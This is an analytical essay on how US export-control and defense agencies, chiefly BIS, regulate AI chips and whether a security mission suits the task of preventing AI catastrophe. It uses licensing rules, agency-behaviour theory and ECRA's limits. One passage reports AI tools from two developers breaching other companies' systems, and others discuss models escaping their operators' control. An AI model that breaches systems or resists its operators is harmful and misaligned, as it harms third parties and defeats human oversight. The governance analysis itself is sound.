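# Export-control and defense agencies as holders of US controls on AI computing power

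## AI computing power and the agencies that control it

AI computing power, or AI compute, means the chips and data centers that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models, and the processing this hardware supplies. In the United States, national-security bodies hold the main legal powers over it. The most important is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses and decides on export licenses for them. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy review its licensing decisions, the intelligence agencies supply it with information, and the president settles disputes that the departments cannot.

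BIS restricts advanced chips mainly to keep them from rival states, especially China. Some researchers also see control over compute as a way to reduce catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that AI causes mass death or comparable harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. That risk can arise inside an American company as well as in a hostile country, and the powers that Congress and presidents created to deal with hostile countries may not work for domestic companies.

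### Why regulators reach for the hardware

Trained models, algorithms and most data can be copied almost for free, but chips cannot. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for regulating compute on this difference and highlights four properties of the hardware. Large-scale training is detectable because it often takes thousands of specialized chips in one data center that draws a great deal of electricity. Chips are excludable because buyers can be prevented from getting them. Computing power is quantifiable because officials can count chips and add up their performance. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. A handful of firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, so a government with influence over those firms has influence over most of the world's supply.

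The same paper, some of whose authors worked at OpenAI, acknowledges that controlling compute has limits. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so a fixed hardware limit becomes less restrictive over time. Some narrow models could be dangerous even with very little compute. Controls also give buyers a reason to smuggle chips or build their own supply chain. For safety in particular, another limit is that a chip count shows roughly how large a model someone could train but not how that model would behave.

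### An export license, step by step

An export control is a rule against sending an item abroad without permission, which is given as a license. Whether a shipment needs a license, and whether the exporter gets one, depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it (the end user) and what they will use it for (the end use). BIS sets out the details in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it issues under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA).

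BIS grades chips like Nvidia's H200 by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 16,000. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case review of exports from the United States to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 falls below both limits. BIS had previously presumed that it would deny license applications for these exports, and it kept that presumption for more powerful chips and for chips shipped to China from a third country.

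The exporter files an application. According to a guide in the National Law Review, it usually includes technical details, quantities and values, the recipients' names, addresses and owners, a statement of end use, and supporting papers such as contracts. For the Shanghai sale, BIS also requires certifications. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. It may ship to China and Macau no more than half as much of the product as it ships to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen its own cloud customers, and the application must list any remote users with ties to eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. Before the chips leave, an independent American laboratory must test a sample to confirm that they are no more powerful than the exporter claims. None of the conditions in BIS's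 summary of the rule concerns the capabilities of the buyer's models or how the buyer tests them.

*Executive Order 12981* (Clinton, 1995) set the sequence for reviewing export license applications, and Congress said in the Export Control Reform Act that licensing should stay consistent with it.

| Stage | Who decides | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | BIS checks the application and refers it | 9 | 9 |
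| Agency review | State, Defense and Energy each recommend approval or denial | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | The chair, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints | 14 | 53 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority vote | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide | 69 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Heads of departments, by majority vote | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide | 85 |
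| President | The president | 5 to appeal | 90 |

Most of the table applies only when the agencies disagree. Certain delays do not count toward the time limits, such as those while American officials check the buyer's premises or wait for a foreign government's assurances, so a hard case can last well beyond 90 calendar days. An agency that sends no recommendation within its 30 days is treated as having no objection. An agency that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the statute and regulation that support it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Central Intelligence Agency sit on the committees but cannot vote.

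Under BIS's rule on the review of license applications, Defense is concerned mainly with items that BIS controls for national security and regional stability, and Energy with nuclear nonproliferation. State has a longer list of concerns, including terrorism, human-rights-related crime control and sanctions. BIS placed the H200 policy in its regional-stability rules, so the Shanghai application falls mainly to Defense and State. BIS itself examines the item, the end use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. Some of that intelligence comes from its Office of Enforcement Analysis, which, according to the Future of Life Institute's *US Agency Mapping*, combines public and classified sources for licensing decisions.

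In practice, the process is less orderly than the table shows. *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, reported that reviewers struggled to see BIS's reports on foreign buyers because BIS kept them on a classified site that few people at Defense and Energy could open. Some officials said they had recommended denial just to start a dispute, because the dispute procedure brings out more information. Defense also named seven licenses from which BIS had dropped conditions after the Operating Committee had agreed to them. BIS responded that the conditions were redundant or irrelevant in five cases and that it had eventually imposed them in the other two.

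Until recently, the Shanghai company had the easier option of leaving the chips in a third country and renting them over the internet. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. An interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 limited this option. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that supplies more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. That threshold equals 750 chips of 16,000 TPP each. The legal basis for the requirement is still the movement or change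 of use of a chip abroad, and BIS did not declare the renting of computing power to be an export in itself.

### Who can do what

BIS can require licenses for chips sent abroad, grant or refuse them, inspect foreign users and fine violators. The Defense Department can review any application, recommend denial and appeal a decision as far as the president, but it cannot issue or refuse a license itself. The intelligence agencies can tell BIS and the reviewing departments whom a buyer is acting for, and can argue their view in committee. The National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy for the president, can direct what BIS writes into its rules but does not process applications.

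The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in the Commerce Department, tests AI systems and has no licensing power over chips. Federal testing depends on the companies' consent. In August 2026 the administration settled the details of voluntary tests that measure the hacking abilities of the most advanced American models, according to Rozen's (2026) *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The underlying order asks developers to share previews of powerful models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the testing framework.

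The stronger legal powers apply to hardware that crosses a border, while the staff who examine AI models have to ask for access to them.

### Two objectives

A security objective is to keep a capability from an adversary, while a catastrophic-risk objective is to prevent a disaster, whoever causes it. Officials and commentators often call both "security" without distinguishing them, and in many cases this causes no problems.

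If a company headquartered in China wants to rent several thousand advanced chips in Malaysia to train a model that could help its users design a biological weapon, refusing a license for those chips serves both objectives. It denies a rival state's industry a capability and removes one place where a catastrophe might start. BIS's November rule has both benefits, but BIS gave only the first as its reason. It said the rule would "undermine the ability of companies headquartered in countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

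An American developer could put the same chips in its own data center in Malaysia and train the same model. The November rule added a license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries because chips sent there might move on to China. But Morrison Foerster notes an exclusion for qualifying buyers with American headquarters, provided that the exporter reports the transaction. This makes sense as a security measure, because an American owner is less likely to pass chips to Beijing. Yet the weapon would be just as deadly. American ownership would not help either if the developer lost control of the model, meaning that the system acted against its operators' wishes and they could not reliably stop it. BIS would have a report of the chips but no license application to refuse. If the developer built in Texas instead, the delivery of chips from an American seller would not be an export.

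The Texas case is plausible. Rozen reported that the voluntary tests of August 2026 came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Those breaches did not cause mass casualties, but they show that harm can start with American developers, and licensing chip exports to China cannot prevent that.

The two objectives can also conflict. The January rule on the H200 gives American customers priority for chips, and BIS justified it by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. Someone who fears accidents at the most advanced laboratories might prefer that those laboratories receive chips more slowly. A defender of the rule could reasonably reply that a secure lead gives American developers time to be careful, which is safer for everyone than a close race. But this holds only if the developers use the time that way,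 and export licenses don't require them to.

### Four questions about an agency's power

Both the chips and the agency that holds a power over compute affect how far that power can serve the catastrophic-risk objective. Four questions show how agencies differ.

A Defense Department official who feared that a foreign buyer would lose control of its AI model could not recommend denial on that ground alone, because the recommendation would need a basis in the statute and the regulations. At the upper levels of review, the order directs the departments to weigh foreign policy, national security, the domestic economy and the spread of weapons, including weapons of mass destruction. That list easily covers an AI-designed pathogen in the hands of a hostile state, but less clearly covers an accident that involves no enemy.

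BIS learns about chips, owners, addresses and stated uses from license applications, and it can send people to check. According to GAO, it made 1,509 end-use checks in fiscal 2023, across every kind of item it controls. The auditors found gaps in its information about foreign buyers, even though this is the subject export officials know best. Judging whether a model is dangerous takes other evidence that an ordinary chip application doesn't contain, such as test results and records of how the system behaved inside the company.

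BIS told the auditors that its workload measures were critical to understanding its work. These measures count things like license applications processed (37,943 in fiscal 2023), parties added to its list of restricted foreign entities, and violations deterred or charged. Penalties also bring BIS public credit. In February 2026 it announced that the equipment maker Applied Materials would pay about $252 million for unlicensed shipments to China, which its *News and Updates* page describes as the second-highest penalty in its history. Preventing an accident at an American laboratory would produce no seized shipment or fine to announce. BIS would not necessarily neglect such work, but its officials would get little credit for it under the existing measures.

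BIS formally answers to the Commerce Secretary. But when it released the November rule on rented computing power, BIS (2026) described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely disclaim authorship of their own regulations, and the wording suggests that the people who decide how to use a power can be quite different from its legal holder. CAISI is in a similar position. By November 2026 it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after the term that the executive branch adopted for AI on September 29. That month PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the center, nominally an independent division of Commerce, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

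## How an agency's mission changes the work it is given

An agency that takes on a new task usually has an older one, with staff trained for that work and superiors who judge them by it. Sociologists, political scientists and economists have studied how this affects the new task. Some of their explanations rest on habit and training and others on rewards, and a government that wants to protect a neglected task needs to know which kind applies.

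### Goal displacement and mission

Goal displacement occurs when an aim that is nearer, easier to measure or better rewarded replaces an organization's stated one. The sociologist Robert K. Merton explained how this happens in a 1940 essay, later included in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). An office needs its officials to behave predictably, so it trains them to follow rules and makes their promotion and pensions depend on it. As a margin of safety, it instills more devotion to the rules than the work requires. In time, officials come to value the rules for their own sake. When an unforeseen case comes up, they apply the rules anyway, even if this defeats the rules' purpose.

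Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused Balchen citizenship papers because he had not lived in the United States continuously for five years. He had spent part of that time in Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition, on a ship that carried the American flag. Merton thought self-interest explained only part of such behavior, and that officials also take pride in their craft and resist changes to it that others impose.

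In *Bureaucracy*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson (1989) argued that each agency builds its culture on its critical tasks. A mission in this sense is the staff's shared idea of their job, which may be narrower than the agency's statutory duties. One of Wilson's cases was the FBI. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) recounts that the bureau long concentrated on bank robberies and kidnappings at the expense of drug trafficking and other organized crime, because robberies and kidnappings were easier to investigate and prosecute, and drug work carried more risk of scandal and corruption.

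Wilson did not think officials simply pursue bigger budgets, and The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies* (2012) describes his attacks on theories that reduced regulators to rational, self-interested actors. He thought a focused mission could help an agency's morale and performance. But front-line staff, managers and executives may each understand the mission differently. Kettl (2012), in *Bureaucratic Breakdown*, draws from Wilson's work the warning that breakdowns between the cultures of these groups can end in disaster. The head of an agency might sincerely accept a new task without changing the daily work of the staff who handle its cases.

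Biber, a law professor, combined this work with economics and argued that agencies systematically underperform on goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones. This can happen even when no industry has captured the agency and its officials want what Congress wants. Officials still need to show results, and they can do so for only some of their work.

His main case is the US Forest Service. In 1960 Congress told it to manage forests for recreation and wildlife as well as timber and water, and in 1976 added duties to protect soil and the diversity of species. Timber output still kept growing through the late 1970s and 1980s. The service judged its field staff partly by timber quotas, and most of the staff were foresters, whose profession had developed around timber. Biologists began to raise concerns about the spotted owl in the 1970s, but the service was slow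 to gather information about it. The service's priorities shifted in the later 1980s and 1990s, partly because it had hired people from other professions.

Biber acknowledges that foresters may have been obeying orders as much as following habit, which weakens the case as evidence about mission. Congressional appropriations committees and the Reagan administration pressed for more timber, and timber sales supplied part of the Forest Service's budget. The agency's slowness in dealing with the owl is better evidence for Biber's view, because an agency can count owls while still producing timber.

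The selection of examples is also a problem. The Cato Institute's *Structured to Fail*, a review of a book by Christopher Carrigan, lists three more agencies with several duties, all well known for regulatory failures. One is the US Minerals Management Service at the time of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Such cases can show how an agency comes to neglect one of its duties, but not how often this happens.

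### A model with two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out the part of the problem that concerns rewards. In their model a principal, such as an employer, gives an agent several tasks. The agent chooses an amount of effort for each, t = (t₁, …, tₙ). This costs the agent C(t) and brings the principal a benefit B(t). The principal may not be able to observe the benefit, but does observe signals:

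x = μ(t) + ε

Here μ(t) is the average result of the effort, and ε is random error with covariance matrix Σ. Pay consists of a fixed wage β plus a reward at rate α for each signal:

w = αᵀx + β

The agent chooses the efforts that maximize αᵀμ(t) − C(t). Knowing this, the principal sets the reward rates to maximize their joint surplus:

B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

The number r measures how much the agent dislikes risk. The last term is a cost because basing rewards on a noisy signal makes the agent's income depend on luck.

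Suppose that there are two tasks and that only the first gives a signal, x = t₁ + ε, with error variance σ². Subscripts on B and C stand for partial derivatives, so B₂ is the benefit of slightly more effort on the second task, and C₁₂ shows how far effort on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other. If the principal wants some of both, the best reward for the first task is:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

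When the tasks compete for the agent's effort (C₁₂ is positive), the best reward for the measured task is lower, and it falls further the more valuable the unmeasured task is. It can be zero or even negative when the signal is perfectly accurate. When the tasks help each other (C₁₂ is negative), the principal should reward the measured task more.

The result is stronger if effort moves freely between the tasks, so that its cost to the agent depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂. The agent will then work on both only if they pay the same rate. Since the second task gives no signal, its rate is zero, and the first must be zero too. Holmstrom and Milgrom used this to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders a bonus for finishing on time. The bonus would lead the builder to neglect the careful work that the homeowner can't easily check. When that work is essential, a fixed wage is best even if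 the builder doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the principal asks.

According to Biber, Congress rewards and punishes agencies with budgets, jurisdiction and unpleasant hearings, while the president can block their rules or remove their political appointees. These methods are less precise than bonuses and take up busy people's time, but officials still learn from them which results bring credit.

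### One hundred staff-days

A hypothetical agency has 100 staff-days to divide between seizing smuggled goods and preventing accidents. Its superiors can count seizures but cannot tell whether an accident would have happened without the agency's work. The agency spends *p* days on prevention and 100 − *p* on seizures. Its staff earn *a* units of credit for each day on seizures and *b* units for each day on prevention, where *b* is initially zero.

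If staff care only about credit, and seizures earn some while prevention earns none, they will spend all their time on seizures. At one unit of credit a day, 100 days of seizures earn 100 units, while 60 days of seizures and 40 of prevention earn only 60. Cutting the rate to a hundredth of a unit lowers the totals to 1 and 0.6, but staff still earn more by spending every day on seizures. They would follow an instruction to spend 40 days on prevention only if the rate were zero, because they would then be indifferent between the two.

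Real officials often care about the work itself. Suppose that prevention also gives them satisfaction worth p − p²/80 units, so that the first day is worth about one unit to them and the fortieth almost nothing. They choose p to maximize:

a(100 − p) + bp + p − p²/80

The best choice is p = 40(1 − a + b), or zero if that number is negative.

| Credit per seizure day (a) | Credit per prevention day (b) | Days on prevention | Days on seizures |
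|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 60 |

Superiors can therefore restore prevention by giving staff less credit for seizures or more for prevention, since the amount of prevention work depends only on the difference between the two rates of credit. A bigger budget does not help, because with 150 staff-days and the same rates, the staff would spend every extra day on seizures.

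Superiors need something to observe before they can give credit for prevention, which raises Merton's problem again. If they count inspection reports, the staff may write more reports without preventing more accidents. Better measurement can also cost too much. Biber cites an estimate from the 1980s that tracking annual changes in one major bird species in a single national forest could cost over a million dollars a year.

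The alternative is to change who does the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that, when two people share many tasks, the employer should give one person the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other person the easiest. In the example, the 40 days could go to a team that never makes seizures. Congress has sometimes done this with whole agencies, as when it split the Atomic Energy Commission to separate nuclear safety from development. Biber warns that separation works badly when tasks are closely connected, because whoever must coordinate the agencies faces the same conflict again.

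Congress can also give another agency a role in a decision. Biber distinguishes agencies that can only comment on a decision from those that can block it, such as the Fish and Wildlife Service, which enforces endangered species protections against other agencies. Defense, State and Energy have a role somewhere between the two when they review export licenses, but their review does little to correct any neglect of accidents, because all three departments look mainly for security dangers.

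### The Coast Guard in the Department of Homeland Security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, which brought together 22 agencies in 2003. According to Biber, critics of the immigration service had argued that serving immigrants and enforcing the law against them interfered with each other, and the act that created the department separated these tasks by dividing the service into three agencies.

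The Coast Guard remained intact when it joined the Department of Homeland Security. GAO (2003) described it as important to port security but also responsible for search and rescue, fisheries and environmental protection, and the interception of drugs and migrants. Cuéllar recounts in *Hidden Environmental and Regulatory Implications of Homeland Security* that a bipartisan group of legislators had tried to keep it out of the department to protect its environmental and safety work.

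*Crisis Bureaucracy* (Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast, 2006) offers a political explanation for such moves. Politicians fight over where to put an agency because its position affects how it interprets the law and uses its discretion. Presidents have reorganized agencies partly to gain control over their functions, including some unrelated to the reorganization's official purpose. The paper also finds this pattern in Franklin Roosevelt's Federal Security Agency and Jimmy Carter's Energy Department. If this explanation is right, a president may welcome the decline of an agency's older task, and measuring that task better would not be enough to save it. Cuéllar argued that the Coast Guard's new missions, budget changes and reorganization together constrained its regulatory work.

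GAO compared the hours that the Coast Guard's boats, ships and aircraft spent on each mission in fiscal 2003 with a baseline from before the September 11 attacks.

| Mission | Change in hours |
|---|---|
| Ports, waterways and coastal security | +1,220% |
| Defense readiness | +518% |
| Interception of undocumented migrants | +81% |
| Ice operations | +44% |
| Aids to navigation | −2% |
| Enforcement against foreign fishing | −16% |
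| Search and rescue | −22% |
| Living marine resources | −26% |
| Interception of illegal drugs | −44% |

The percentages are hard to compare because a mission that started with few hours can grow by a large percentage without taking many hours from the others. But the changes in port security, rescue and marine resources are in the direction the theory predicts. The declines occurred even though the service's budget had risen 32 percent since the attacks, according to GAO's *Coast Guard Programs*.

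Among the older missions, however, hours for ice operations rose, and hours for buoys and other aids to navigation barely changed. In 2003 GAO had found search and rescue hours close to their historical level, which is hard to reconcile with the 22 percent fall in the table. The two reports' different baselines may explain some of the difference. Neither set of hours measures how many people the Coast Guard saved.

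The timing also weakens the case that the Department of Homeland Security pulled the Coast Guard away from drug enforcement. In November 2002, before the Coast Guard joined the department, GAO reported that patrol boats normally used for drug enforcement were still guarding harbors. The Coast Guard had reassigned them because of the September 11 attacks, so the new department cannot have caused the shift. It may have made the shift harder to reverse, but the figures don't show whether it did.

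Drug interception is a bigger problem for the theory that agencies favor work they can measure. Drug seizures are easy to count, yet this mission lost the largest share of its hours. Its hours fell again two decades later, by 62 percent between fiscal 2021 and 2023, while hours for migrant interception rose by 66 percent, according to Military Times' *Coast Guard hurt drug interdiction by focusing on migrants, GAO says* (2026). The Coast Guard had moved boats and aircraft to migrant work, which its officials told auditors saved lives and had higher priority. In the underlying report, GAO also found that the Coast Guard lacked effective performance measures for migrant work.

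Drug seizures fell from 218 to 112 over those years, but the weight of the drugs seized fell only about 23 percent, from 143,000 to 110,000 kilograms. The drop in hours therefore overstates the loss on at least one measure of results. The Coast Guard also blamed search-and-rescue demands and smugglers who had become better at evading it.

These episodes suggest that a superior's priorities can matter more than a convenient statistic. In the invented example, a and b should stand for all the credit superiors give, whatever they base it on. Counting affects that credit most when nobody at the top has clearly said which task comes first. A safety task could do well inside a security agency if the president or a department head kept it a top priority, but it would depend on that person's attention.

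### Predictions for a security agency with a safety task

A security agency is likely to handle safety work well when one decision serves both security and safety, such as refusing to sell chips to a hostile buyer. It is more likely to neglect safety work that competes with security work for staff, as would happen if it also had to prevent accidents and loss of control at American AI companies. That work involves no adversary to identify, and its successes are hard to count. If the agency restricted an American developer solely because its system might escape control, with no foreign buyer or spy involved, that would be evidence against this prediction.

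The first sign of neglect should be gaps in what the agency knows. It would be slow to gather information outside its usual work, as the Forest Service was with the spotted owl. It might learn who owns a data center and whether a foreign state could steal the model weights (the numbers learned in training, which let anyone who has them run the model) long before it asks how the model behaves in tests. The theory would look weaker if the agency sought test results and accident reports early, hired people who could judge them, and changed its decisions as a result.

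Goal displacement can also occur after an agency starts safety work. Officials might treat the number of companies that file reports as a measure of how safe the companies are. BIS already describes its workload by counting applications and violations, so it would be natural for it to count reports too. If officials rejected complete paperwork because they doubted the safety of the system it described, that would be evidence against goal displacement.

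A security crisis would be a harder test. The Coast Guard's experience suggests that an agency will move staff and equipment to the urgent threat, and that some will not come back for years. If an agency kept its safety staff at work through such a crisis, or quickly replaced those it had lent, its mission would be less of an obstacle than the theory implies.

The speed of change could help distinguish between these explanations. If rewards are the main cause, staff should put more effort into preventing accidents soon after their superiors start giving credit for it. If training and culture matter more, as Merton and Wilson thought, the change should come only once the agency has hired and promoted different people. At the Forest Service, that took well over a decade after the 1976 law.

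An agency's neglect of accident prevention would not by itself show that its mission was the cause. Its statute may exclude accidents, it may have no money for the work, or the White House may have told it to do something else. Evidence about mission has to come from cases where the law allowed the work and the agency had the means to do it. Those cases should also be compared with civilian regulators. If civilian regulators neglect accident prevention just as much, the reason is probably that it is hard to measure, and moving the power out of a security agency would not solve the problem.

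## The Export Control Reform Act and the purposes it allows

BIS cannot fairly be blamed for not doing work that the law does not allow. Most of its powers over AI compute come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which limits both why officials may impose controls and what kinds of conduct they may control. The limits on reasons can be stretched because they depend on phrases like "national security", but the limits on conduct are firmer and are the main obstacle to using the Act against an accident inside the United States.

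The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) has no expiration date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, so Congress does not have to revisit the Act's purposes to keep it in force. The previous export statute lapsed in 2001, and the president kept the export regulations in force with an emergency order (Moloney 2025, *BIS Meets Loper Bright*).

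### Eleven paragraphs of policy

Congress set out those purposes in section 4811 of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title. Paragraph 1 allows export controls only after officials have fully considered the effect on the US economy, and only as far as necessary for one of two purposes. The first is to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US national security. The second is to significantly further US foreign policy or fulfill the United States' declared international obligations.

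Paragraph 2 is more specific. It covers items for use in spreading weapons of mass destruction or conventional weapons, in destabilizing arms purchases, in terrorism, and in military programs that could threaten the United States or its allies. It also covers "activities undertaken specifically to cause significant interference with or disruption of critical infrastructure". All of these involve people who want weapons or intend harm. The word "specifically" seems to exclude a power failure that an AI system caused by mistake.

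The rest of paragraph 2 lists broader purposes, which include preserving American military superiority, strengthening the defense industry, working with the forces of NATO and other allies, and keeping international commitments. They also include carrying out foreign policy, "including the protection of human rights and the promotion of democracy". The last purpose is to concentrate controls on core technologies that could pose a serious security threat.

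Under paragraph 3, national security requires American leadership in science and technology, and keeping that lead requires American companies to be competitive in world markets. Officials must continually assess how controls affect that leadership and avoid harming it. A control that slowed American AI laboratories for safety would conflict with paragraph 3, unless its defenders could show that a disaster would harm the industry more than the slowdown would.

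Paragraphs 4 to 6 state a preference for controls that other countries share. They also state that unilateral US controls are less effective when buyers can easily get the item elsewhere. This is a problem for any control on an American model with a close foreign equivalent.

Paragraphs 7 to 10 are mostly about administration. Under them, officials should keep the lists clear, decide promptly, enforce the rules and coordinate them with reviews of foreign investment. Under paragraph 8, the export control system should also have the "flexibility to be adapted to address new threats in the future". Anyone arguing that the Act covers AI risks Congress did not foresee in 2018 could cite this wording.

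Paragraph 11 allows officials to use the Act "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the first ten paragraphs. Taken literally, this would require each control to help NATO forces work together, protect human rights and strengthen the defense industry all at once, which hardly any control could do. A more workable reading is that officials must stay within the list and cannot pursue one objective while ignoring the others. On either reading, a purpose outside the list is not a lawful basis for a control.

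### What counts as an export

Section 4812 directs the president to control two kinds of conduct to carry out this policy. The first is the export, reexport or in-country transfer of items under US jurisdiction. The U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter defines these terms. An item can be a commodity, software or technology, so both chips and model weights can qualify. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", or the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. A reexport goes from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a single foreign country.

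None of these definitions covers a purely domestic sale of chips or the training that follows it.

The Act also covers the activities of "United States persons", wherever they are, that relate to nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, certain chemical plants, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. A United States person includes anyone in the United States, and the activity can be covered even if no item crosses a border. The last category included only foreign military intelligence services until Congress widened it in December 2022.

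The word "foreign" qualifies the maritime projects and the services but not the biological weapons. Read literally, the law could therefore require an American to get a license to help another American build a biological weapon in Ohio. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argued in a 2023 article that an American who used an AI model to develop such a weapon anywhere in the world would already be breaking export rules. But the same article says that the rules cannot apply to activity entirely inside the United States that involves no foreign persons, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim. The answer makes little practical difference, since making biological weapons is a crime under other laws and neither reading covers an AI system that is dangerous but has no link to a listed weapon or service.

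### The tools

Section 4813 of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title (2021) lists 16 powers of the Commerce Secretary. BIS has used them to create several overlapping tools.

| Tool | What it covers | When someone needs a license |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Control List | Goods, software and technology that BIS has listed | The item and its destination match an entry |
| Entity List | Shipments to foreign parties that BIS has named | The recipient is on the list |
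| Catch-all controls | Items of any kind, listed or not | The exporter knows the item will help make or use missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons |
| US-person controls | Services and other help from Americans | The American knows the help may benefit such weapons or certain foreign military intelligence work |
| "Is informed" letter | The activity that BIS describes in the letter | The company has received the letter |
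| Deemed-export rule | Controlled technology or source code inside the United States | A foreign national from a restricted country would get access to it |

The Commerce Control List has more than 3,000 entries, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law and AI. The list's AI software entries were narrow at that time; one, for example, covered software for training neural networks to analyze geospatial images.

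To add a party to the Entity List, BIS's regulations require "specific and articulable facts" that give reasonable cause to believe the party is acting, or is likely to act, against US security or foreign policy interests. The statute describes the Entity List as a list of foreign persons, so BIS cannot put an American laboratory on it.

The catch-all controls depend on what the exporter knows. CSET explains that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and that an exporter cannot escape the controls by deliberately avoiding the facts. The US-person controls apply even when the software involved is foreign or free to download. Under these controls, "support" for a weapon can be any contract or service that the US person knows may help it.

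If BIS thinks an activity could contribute to a prohibited use, it can also tell a company that it needs a license, and the requirement takes effect at once. It did this to Nvidia on August 26, 2022, for sales of certain chips to China and Russia. Six weeks later it used the same "could involve" authority to restrict Americans from helping China make advanced chips. This extended a control originally about weapons, and CSET points out that it put help with chipmaking on the same legal footing as help with nuclear or biological weapons.

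The deemed-export rule is the main way that export controls apply inside American laboratories. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, explains that releasing technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under this rule, a company that lets a Chinese engineer read controlled source code in California has exported it to China.

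All these item controls have a large gap because BIS generally does not regulate software or information that its owner has published, meaning released for anyone to have and pass on.

### Emerging technologies

Section 4817 of the U.S. Code requires the president to lead a continuing effort to identify emerging and foundational technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States". Officials draw on public and classified information, reviews of foreign investments and advice from outside committees. They must weigh how far a technology has developed abroad, how controls would affect its development at home, and how well controls would limit its spread to other countries. They must also let the public comment. The Commerce Department then sets the controls, starting with letters to individual companies if necessary. With some exceptions, it must at least require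 a license for exports to countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

Cremean concludes that AI hardware and software both qualify as emerging and foundational technologies, but that the three factors favor restraint. Chip controls might bring small, short-term benefits. Most software controls would achieve little, because people can copy code and buyers can turn to open models. One of Cremean's examples is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built a leading model despite the chip controls, partly with chips it had acquired before the controls took effect. But DeepSeek has called its shortage of computing power its main obstacle, so the example also supports the case for controls.

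All three factors concern competition and the spread of technology between countries. Section 4817 doesn't stop officials from considering how likely a technology is to cause an accident, but it doesn't require them to. A search for technologies "essential" to the country is also poorly suited to finding ones that might be too dangerous to build.

### Weak checks on BIS

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, agencies usually have to publish proposed rules, consider comments and defend the result in court. Section 4821 of the U.S. Code exempts ECRA from most of these requirements, with exceptions in its penalty and anti-boycott provisions. The 1979 export statute had a similar exemption, but its *Administrative procedure and judicial review* section also stated that Congress wanted the public to comment on new controls before they took effect, where practicable. Section 4821 has no such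 statement, but it requires the president to notify two congressional committees of changes to the regulations in advance and explain them.

A company can still argue in court that BIS acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers, but it will probably lose. Under the test in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (Millett, 2022), the company must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute. An ordinary mistake about what the law means is not enough.

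BIS accused FedEx of 53 violations involving aircraft parts it carried to blacklisted organizations in France and Pakistan. FedEx's screening software flagged a recipient only if the name exactly matched one on the Entity List. The company paid $500,000 to settle and later sued, arguing that Commerce could not hold a carrier liable for unknowingly helping an illegal export. The appeals court sided with Commerce.

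These weak checks would help a government that had to restrict a dangerous model within days, but would equally help one that used safety as a pretext to punish a company.

### A foreign group designs a biological weapon

If a terrorist group abroad uses an American company's model to design a pathogen, the Act's purposes clearly apply. Paragraph 2 names both terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, which by definition include biological weapons. A company that sent the group its model weights, knowing how the group planned to use them, would need a license under the catch-all controls even if the weights were not on any control list.

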